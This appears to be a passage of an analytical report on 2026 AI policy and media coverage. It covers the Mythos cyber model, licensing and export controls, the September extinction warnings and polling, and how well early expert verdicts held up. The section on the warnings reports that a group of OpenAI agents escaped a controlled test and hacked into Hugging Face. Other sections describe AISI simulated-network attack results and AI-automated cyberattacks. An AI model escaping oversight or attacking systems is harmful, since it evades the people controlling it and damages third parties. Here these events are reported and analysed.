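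CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It says that concern about Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach" and that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, still had the upper hand. It notes that the scheme was voluntary and that most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. On that view, the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

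Part of the disagreement comes from what each article covers. Mehta and Williams judged the order of 2 June and did not discuss the export controls. Rinehart wrote on 15 July, after the government had shown that it could make a model unavailable. The order supports the CSIS reading because a clause rules out any mandatory licensing requirement under its section on new models. But that clause does not limit the powers that the Commerce Department already had under export law, which the department used ten days later.

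Just Security took a position between these two, arguing that the order laid the groundwork for a workable compulsory system but that the administration had then refused to make it binding. Yet on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, OpenAI accepted this as the best way to work with the administration but did not want such vetting to become permanent. The administration had no quarrel with OpenAI, so its influence over this release makes it harder to explain the new practice as a grudge against Anthropic.

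In early July, Fortune (2026) described the result as essentially a licensing regime, though officials denied that it was one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reported that the administration had finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) also used the phrase "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who was allowed to see it.

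This outcome supports Rinehart's view of the practice, while CSIS was right about the text. It also partly confirms the fear Sacks expressed in May, although the government relied more on export law and private pressure than on the order he had tried to stop. How much news coverage contributed is a separate question, because a large policy change could have had other causes, and coverage could have had a real effect even on a modest order.

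### What the coverage probably did

The strongest case that the news had an effect comes from outside the United States. Canada's finance ministry, its central bank and the country's main banks met on 10 April, three days after the launch and one day after Bloomberg reported the Treasury meeting. A ministry spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic's model was among the subjects. The Telegraph reported that the Bank of England would also meet bank and insurance executives. A few days later, finance officials from around the world gathered in Washington for the spring meetings. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that the model had added "a layer of dread" to conversations there that were otherwise dominated by the war in the Middle East.

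Most of these officials had no access to Mythos, and the reports do not describe Anthropic briefing them, so they had fewer sources than Bessent did. The exception is Britain, where Anthropic had briefed people. Central bankers also talk to one another often, and the Canadians could have heard from the Federal Reserve directly. But the news reached all of them at once, and they learned from it that the American authorities were alarmed, which may have persuaded them more than anything Anthropic had written.

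The coverage probably made it harder for the administration to do nothing. After 4 May people outside the government knew that an order was being prepared, so each delay made news. Axios reported that the effort had stalled, and in the same story Representative Josh Gottheimer demanded that the administration stop wasting time. Trump then cancelled the ceremony while executives were on their way, which made the failure far more visible than if the draft had been dropped in private. Mehta and Williams thought the administration had recognised that it must show some action. Pressure from publicity may help explain why Trump signed an order he had called off twelve days earlier.

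The publicity also helped the order's opponents. The reaction to Hassett's televised comparison with drug approval forced officials to promise that they were not planning a new bureaucracy, which made a compulsory system harder to propose. Many of the May stories came from unnamed officials and industry sources. Some of them were presumably trying to win an argument inside the government by making it public, so the press was partly relaying messages between factions that already held their views.

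A rough way to judge the influence of the press is to imagine the same spring without coverage. Anthropic would still have briefed the government, Bessent would probably still have warned the banks, and the jailbreak report would still have reached officials in June. The order might have come later, or the lobbyists might have killed it in May without anyone noticing. Foreign governments would have lost the most, because many of them could not test the model and relied mainly on the news for information about it. By May some European governments were asking for access to Mythos so they could run their own security tests, and in October Conner still could not tell whether the American framework allowed companies to share such models with them.

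## What did the wave of extinction warnings in September 2026 change?

Polls suggest that the extinction warnings of September 2026 hardly changed people's overall view of AI, though they probably made more people think about it. The alarm began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within a week, American breakfast shows were discussing the end of humanity. The earlier alarm over Mythos had begun with a product that almost nobody could use. Because this one began with a resignation instead of a product launch, it should be easier than usual to tell how the warnings themselves affected public opinion.

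### From a post to the evening news

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. His post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and 173 million by 25 September. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it was much lower.

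Coxon was not the first to leave in this way. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements at the leading laboratories since 2023. In July, more than 1,100 employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. But this time a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

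On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive joined in. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI models and because, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach a global agreement. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

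On Monday, NBC's *Today* opened with "Doomsday warning!", and co-host Savannah Guthrie said that leading developers saw humanity as at risk. Her statement was closer to what Coxon and Hubinger had said than to Amodei's botnet scenario. On Tuesday, ABC's David Muir credited the 10% estimate to "a former AI researcher", apparently merging Coxon, who had resigned, with Hubinger, who had not. Both quotations come from Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), an opinion column that accuses the networks of frightening their viewers. Its writer had reason to pick the most alarming lines, so they don't show what typical reports were like.

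Muir opened his bulletin with President Trump's reply. Trump had called the fears a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ. ABC's viewers therefore heard the warning and its most powerful critic in the same minute, whereas most participants in the experiments on extinction stories read a warning on its own.

### What else happened in those weeks

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra five days before Coxon's post complicates the comparison. Some people were trying a much stronger model in the same week that they read the extinction warnings. The company's talk of an "AGI era" may also have made warnings about superintelligence easier to believe.

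Any change in opinion could have come from Coxon's post, the television reports, the Hugging Face incident, the new model or the election campaign. The incident was a real and alarming event before Coxon wrote anything. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had published its investigation on 26 August. Candidates in the November midterm elections were already arguing about data centres. Coxon's post also reached many people directly, without going through journalists.

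The episode does remove one difficulty, which is that readers can test some claims for themselves. Someone who reads that a chatbot invents facts can open the chatbot and check, but nobody can check an extinction warning that way, so what people believed about it depended mostly on whom they trusted.

### Polls before and after

The most useful polls repeated a question in the same words. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes one, a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September. It found that 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The "new high" in the headline is a high only since March, when the pollsters first asked the question. The rise since August could be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about three points, which makes the margin on the difference between them about four.

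In the same survey, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. If the increase was real and came entirely from this group, about 4% of the group changed their answer.

Answers to a second repeated question changed even less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

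YouGov asked in July whether AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC asked a similar question in late September, in the poll that Labow reported.

| | Before 8 September | After | Same pollster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% | Yes |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | About the same (March) | 53% | Yes |
| AI is developing too quickly | 63% (July) | 64% | No |
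| The same, Democrats | 68% | 76% | No |
| The same, Republicans | 56% | 54% | No |

The total barely differs, but the gap between the parties is 12 points in July and 22 in September. Differences between the pollsters' methods could account for much of that, but a longer series also shows a widening gap, in this case between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Concern was already growing before Coxon. YouGov (2025) had found more Americans worried about the end of the human race than earlier that year, and Park reported growing concern about AI in general as of June 2026.

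Trump's remark might have widened the divide by making belief in the danger a partisan matter, but it hadn't brought most Republicans round to his view. When AP-NORC interviewed them about ten days after the ABC bulletin, more than half still thought AI was developing too fast. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

### The figures for extinction itself

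Side by side, the year's headline numbers on extinction appear to show a sharp rise in fear. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters, interviewed around the start of June, thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In mid-September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). By the end of the month, Quinnipiac's figure was 73%.

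But the questions were different. The one in Jain's poll was about what was likely, the second was about what could happen, and Quinnipiac asked whether people were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Someone who gives extinction a one in fifty chance could answer no to the first and yes to the other two. The closest earlier question to Quinnipiac's is from 2023, when YouGov surveyed 20,810 Americans and found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Concern has probably grown a good deal in the three years since, but these polls don't show how much of that growth came in September.

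Headline writers added to the confusion. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. People can believe that it could without being terrified from day to day, as many do about nuclear war.

The extinction warnings also did not push other worries about AI aside. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's experimental findings.

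AI's salience, meaning how much the subject is on people's minds, does seem to have risen. In Jain's June poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and most of those who thought extinction likely did not name it. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites Blue Rose Research polling which suggests that AI's salience rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. Agenda-setting research would predict this. The rise could still be small, though, because a year's change may be slight for a subject that started so low.

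### What politicians and companies did

Some politicians responded to the warnings immediately. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

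The warnings probably did more to draw attention to the bill than to inspire it, since legislators seldom design a new government department in a few days. The bill also went further than most voters wanted. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% favoured slowing AI development and 30% favoured stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. By November, Casar was prioritising a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

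The White House rejected the warnings. Johnston describes it reposting a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement, many of whose members work on or fund AI safety. Trump also framed AI as a race again, and Fox News quoted him in a headline as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Only three months earlier, he had signed an order on testing AI models after private briefings about a specific danger to computer systems. The public warnings about a much larger and vaguer danger were instead called a hoax.

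The clearest practical change was Amodei's commitment to let outside evaluators into Anthropic without waiting for its rivals. In October, Anthropic said that six METR staff had employee-like access. Coxon's resignation probably did not cause this, though it may have affected the timing. Amodei's essay appeared days after Coxon quit, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), but both of Amodei's stated reasons date from the summer, and the July letter had already asked for "pacing". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary steps.

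### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics thought the warnings were advertising and that reporters had fallen for it. Gary Marcus sums up the companies' routine as "scare, hype, release". The technology historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats an industry's boasts as warnings. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) applies the word to people in the industry, who he thinks make frightening predictions to show off how powerful their technology is.

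Money was at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public, had told investors of a potential $30 trillion market, and was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage, and a company that is ahead when everyone slows down together keeps its lead.

One version of the charge is that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, and Coxon is a bad example of that. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is his own account, but a former employer could easily contradict it if it were false. Karpf also accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine.

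A second version is that warnings sell products whatever the motive. The usual reply is that a company gives up sales when it withholds a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Mythos. That reply is weaker for Mythos, which Anthropic said was not ready for general release anyway. Fable 5 followed nine weeks later, much as Marcus's formula predicts, but the June export controls then kept it off the market for almost three weeks. Publicity that encourages officials to see a product as a weapon can also cost a company sales.

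The public seems to have believed the warnings without warming to the people who gave them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Investors and corporate customers may react quite differently, since a model that frightens the Treasury may also seem powerful enough to be worth buying. Share prices and sales after each warning would be better evidence of their reaction than opinion polls.

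The third version is that if warnings lead to costly regulation, large companies can afford to comply but small ones may not. I find this version the hardest to dismiss, and it doesn't depend on Coxon's equity or Mythos's sales.

### Who paid for the opposite message

Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets by keyword, identified dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called safety advocates a "doomer cult" or tied them to the "woke left", and others attacked METR. All nine lines of attack existed before Coxon's resignation and spiked immediately after it. Among the most active accounts were people connected to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to Leading the Future, a political group the firm helps fund, and to the White House.

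This is a fair reply to the claim that the whole industry profits from fear, because investors don't normally pay to suppress messages that benefit them. It does not answer the third version of the charge. Andreessen Horowitz backs many smaller companies, so if regulation would protect the largest companies, we would expect the firm to oppose it.

Johnston's evidence also has limits. He chose the accounts because they were pushing this message, so he can't say what share of all criticism they produced. Posting in the same week doesn't prove coordination, since everyone was reacting to the same news. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are working to publicise warnings about AI. Voters in September were hearing from organised campaigners on both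 sides, and each side accused the other of running an organised campaign.

### Ten per cent of what?

Jones criticizes journalists most sharply, saying they "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, goes further, calling the extinction claims completely unsubstantiated and saying the people making them lack the credentials to do so. Reporters also complain. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, writes that Coxon's post left readers anxious and unsure what to do, and Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, finds the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers".

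They are right about the number. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a personal estimate with no past cases to base it on, but television viewers could easily mistake it for a measurement. A reporter could have asked him which steps lead from today's models to extinction, which step he thinks is least likely, and what would make him lower the figure.

The critics go too far when they conclude that there was no evidence of anything. Jones writes that there is none for AI improving itself, but Amodei says this has begun at Anthropic and across the industry, and he links to the companies' own descriptions. Bode objects that software is nowhere near human awareness, but agents don't need awareness to attack a company's computers, as a swarm of OpenAI's did in July. That incident is evidence that AI systems can pursue goals nobody gave them. It is much harder to say how far it supports an estimate of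 human extinction, which is the question Guthrie's viewers most needed somebody to ask.

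## How reliable are experts who judge a model on the day it appears?

Many claims about a new model can be checked within months, unlike estimates of the risk of human extinction. Outside researchers get access, rival companies catch up, and the predicted harms either appear or don't. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, several well-known commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled. When Anthropic announced Mythos eight months later, others concluded that criminals would soon be able to hack almost anything. Both conclusions went too far. People who tried to calm the alarm over Mythos were right about the first few months, but they underestimated the model.

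### The first verdicts on Mythos

Friedman (2026) made the best-known alarmed predictions in his New York Times column, *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*. He wrote that bad actors with such a tool could hack pretty much every major software system, and that children might take down the power grid by accident. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research director whom Friedman consulted, expected "the complete democratisation of cyberattack capabilities". In *Wipe out a 'civilization'?*, Chabria told Los Angeles Times readers that the model could get into just about any computer system, "no matter how secure", within days if not hours. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* similarly said the model could get into "almost any computer on Earth".

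Anthropic had claimed less than that. A flaw in an operating system, like those Anthropic had reported, does not let an attacker into every machine that runs the system, because many machines have other defences and some flaws only crash a program.

The day after the announcement, Gary Marcus published the main sceptical reply, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the tests were too easy because Anthropic had turned off "sandboxing", the barrier that keeps a hijacked program away from the rest of a computer. He also argued that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work "in a simplified preparation", and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models.

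A week later the computer scientist Cal Newport agreed in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. He pointed out that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown flaws and had scored 66.6% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.1% for Mythos. He called this solid incremental progress. But the improvement sounds much less incremental when the same scores are stated as failure rates, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

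The security researcher Bruce Schneier was harder to place on either side. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the launch a publicity play that had worked on breathless reporters. But he also wrote that the new models could turn flaws into working attacks without human help, and that the people panicking were right about the problem. He could not say whether the big change had just happened, had happened six months earlier, or was still six months away.

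### One experiment, cited four times

Much of the sceptical case depended on a single test by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Fort, described giving eight small, cheap models the code that contained two of the flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, and another classified the code as safe.

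These models had a much easier task than Mythos. AISLE gave them the faulty function, sometimes with a hint about what to look for, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. Fort acknowledged the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit such a flaw by themselves.

On 9 April AISLE added a more revealing test, after an outsider, Chase Brower, found that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE gave six models both the faulty and the repaired code, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the faulty code.

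In a program with 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, models that raise a false alarm two thirds of the time would flag about 666 healthy functions along with the faulty one, and someone would have to check them all. The real false alarm rate would probably be lower, since repaired code looks a lot like faulty code and most functions don't. Even so, it is hard to call this a replication of Mythos's discoveries.

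The FreeBSD attack code was more than 1,000 bytes long, but the flaw left room for only about 300, so Mythos delivered the code in pieces over 15 separate requests. The small models also failed to propose this step, the cleverest part of the attack. Several proposed other workarounds, which AISLE did not test.

AISLE had a commercial reason to play down Mythos. Fort's main conclusion was that the system built around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE sells such a system. The company later used the experiment in a marketing piece, *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*. But AISLE also scanned FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished with it and found three more flaws. By late June it had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used software library, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*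 (2026). These discoveries are better evidence for Fort's argument than the April experiment, because nobody had shown the system where to look.

So many people cited the experiment that it seemed to have been repeated. Newport listed a report by the head of Hugging Face and then Fort's experiment as a separate finding, but a reader pointed out under his post that the report just quoted Fort. Marcus had also relied on the Hugging Face report, and Schneier wrote that AISLE had been able to "replicate the vulnerabilities". Someone who read all three writers could easily have counted four independent confirmations.

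### What the AI Security Institute found

The first detailed outside check came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has run hacking tests on AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed 73% of expert-level tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

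AISI also built simulated networks to see whether a model could carry out a whole attack. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps to take over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, and was the first to finish it.

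| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | never | never |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, and 3 of 10 in later figures | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and from later AISI testing. Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons, because even if two models were equally good, a gap as wide as that between three and six successes would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The expert-level scores vary too. When AISI compared Mythos with GPT-5.5, it put Mythos at 68.6% instead of 73%, and GPT-5.5 at 71.4%.

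AISI noted that its test networks had no defensive staff or software, and that the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Chabria's phrase "no matter how secure" went well beyond AISI's findings.

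The results also counted against the sceptics. Newport had suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks, but it was the first model to complete a 32-step attack. Marcus's claim that progress was merely incremental can be checked against AISI's estimates of how long a hacking task models can complete, measured by the time the task takes people. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster rate.

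AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Still, the sceptics' comfort depended on an assumption few of them stated, that an improvement in line with the trend is small. If the trend is a doubling every few months, a model can be exactly on it and still be a serious problem.

They were right that Mythos wouldn't stay unique. GPT-5.5 matched it within weeks (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). Later in the year, a researcher used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, to find new flaws in real software (Aspen Digital, *Beyond Model Restrictions*). RUSI had predicted soon after the launch that this class of capability would spread. But the model that matched Mythos in May was also one of the world's most advanced, unlike the small, cheap models in AISLE's experiment.

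### Did the attacks come?

For five months the sceptics seemed to be winning the argument. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis in Insurance Journal, quoted security professionals who thought the official response went further than the evidence justified. One person with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle "for months if not years", and that checking and repairing them was the hard part. But the article also reported that Google had just caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw, the first known case of its kind.

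In June Marcus noted that the world had not ended. In September software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks might come within months, while experts still saw no matching increase in attacks that exploit software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

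Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In November the FBI (2026) also warned that ARTEX, a free program that uses AI to automate break-ins, let people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. On 5 December the bureau said that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) covered the same warning.

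This looks a lot like Mundie's "democratisation", though the attackers did not use Mythos. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that they were combining free hacking programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that their attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. CSIS's early assessment, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, had similarly predicted that AI would mainly make existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible.

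AISI's caveat about undefended networks also became somewhat weaker. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models had solved the hardest test network AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)). fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the network was hardened and that one model broke in on every run. In April nobody had evidence that a model could do this, so the people who claimed it then were guessing, even if later results have given them some support.

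The table gives each April claim a mark based on what was known in early December.

| Claim in April | Made by | Result by December |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos can get into almost any system, however secure | Chabria, *How scary is Claude Mythos?* | Unsupported |
| Small-time attackers will gain powerful tools | Friedman, Mundie | Mostly right, with other models and old flaws |
| Children could take down the power grid | Friedman | Has not happened |
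| The model is not an immediate threat | Marcus | Right for about five months |
| Cheap models can do much of the same | Marcus, Newport, Schneier, Fort | Right for recognising a flaw in code picked out for them, unproven for the rest |
| The improvement is only incremental | Marcus, Newport | Wrong on AISI's measure |
| The problem is real but its timing is unclear | Schneier | Right |

Schneier's mark is less impressive than it looks, because his claim would have fitted almost any timing. The power-grid prediction could also still come true. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported that the NCSC expects AI-powered malware to hit British infrastructure by 2028, though it expects the attackers to be criminals, not schoolchildren.

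Warnings about attacks are also hard to judge fairly because they can prompt people to prevent the attacks. The NCSC's chief executive said that the Linux project alone had repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. If some of that work was a response to Mythos, the warnings partly caused the quiet summer for which the sceptics are getting credit.

### GPT-5 and the claim that progress had stalled

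Marcus and Newport had also judged GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 after a long build-up. Sam Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. Within days Marcus published a post titled *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. Newport then argued in the New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that companies were no longer getting large gains from building bigger models and were now refining the ones they had. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" of a rapid take-off had been wrong.

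The skeptics had some good evidence. GPT-5 still made elementary mistakes, was plainly not AGI, and was a modest step beyond o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. But a modest step in that time can still be fast progress. On launch day, METR published an estimate that GPT-5 could complete, half of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. At that rate, the length of tasks a model can complete would double in a little over six months, roughly the pace METR had found for the previous six years.

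People were disappointed with GPT-5 partly because they compared it with GPT-4, released more than two years earlier, and with OpenAI's publicity. Much of the progress since GPT-4 had already reached users through o1 and o3, so little of it was new at launch. Some early testers' judgments also reflected a fault in the software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question. It broke down on launch day, and Altman said this had made the model seem much dumber.

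AI progress did not stall after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, was released that July, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, declared it saturated. Epoch had revised the problems in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but no plausible revision explains a gap of more than 90 points. Models also got better at hacking, which almost nobody mentioned in the verdicts of August 2025, and GPT-5.5 could finish AISI's 32-step attack.

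Newport may still have been right that gains would come from refining models, but he wrongly assumed they would be small. The claims that GPT-5 was a modest step and was not AGI have both held up, though the prediction that progress would stay modest over the next year was wrong.

### Why quick judgments go wrong

Hardly anyone who judged Mythos in April could use it. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had said that its human reviewers agreed with 89% of Mythos's severity ratings for 198 flaws, but not how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't there, a measure on which the small models had done badly. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, which did have access, later said that Mythos helped experienced staff reduce false alarms, but he gave no figures, and Cisco was a partner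 in the project.

Vague words also made the experts' judgments less reliable. There is no agreed measure of "overblown", "incremental" or "step change", so two experts can accept all the same numbers and still contradict each other, as the two readings of Newport's benchmark scores show. Vague claims can also become stronger as people repeat them. Schneier said in his April posts that AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's findings with cheaper models, but the blurb for his interview in The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* said that many smaller models were "just as capable".

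Time pressure is another reason early judgments can be unreliable. AISLE published its test within two days of the launch and checked the repaired code only after an outsider suggested it. By then the result that all eight models had found the flaw was already spreading, and Newport repeated it the following week without mentioning the false alarms.

Experts can have an interest in praising a model or in dismissing it. Anthropic gained from Mythos seeming powerful, and AISLE gained from it seeming replaceable. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* opened with a disclosure that its author was engaged to an Anthropic employee. Critics with no money at stake can still have a reputation to protect. Someone known for saying that AI is overhyped could damage that reputation by saying that a product deserves the hype, and people known for predicting disaster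 face the same problem. Part of Fort's argument was true even though it was self-serving, so a person's interest is a reason to look for other evidence but doesn't show that the person is wrong.

Journalists also choose whom to quote. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" (Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*), a word that fits a headline much better than AISI's paragraph about missing defenders. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. The experts the media sought out most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

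Tetlock's explanation was that people who see everything through one big idea make confident, memorable guests, while people who draw on many ideas forecast better but keep adding qualifications. His experts were predicting elections and wars, so the finding may not apply exactly to software. But it suggests that the experts on television on launch day are not a random sample of those who know the subject, and that their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

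### How well have forecasters predicted AI?

Forecasters who state probabilities are easier to evaluate than commentators because their predictions can be scored. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included subject experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants estimated the probability that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' median was 2.3% and the experts' was 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which gives Brier scores of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (0.086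 − 1)² = 0.84 for the experts. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

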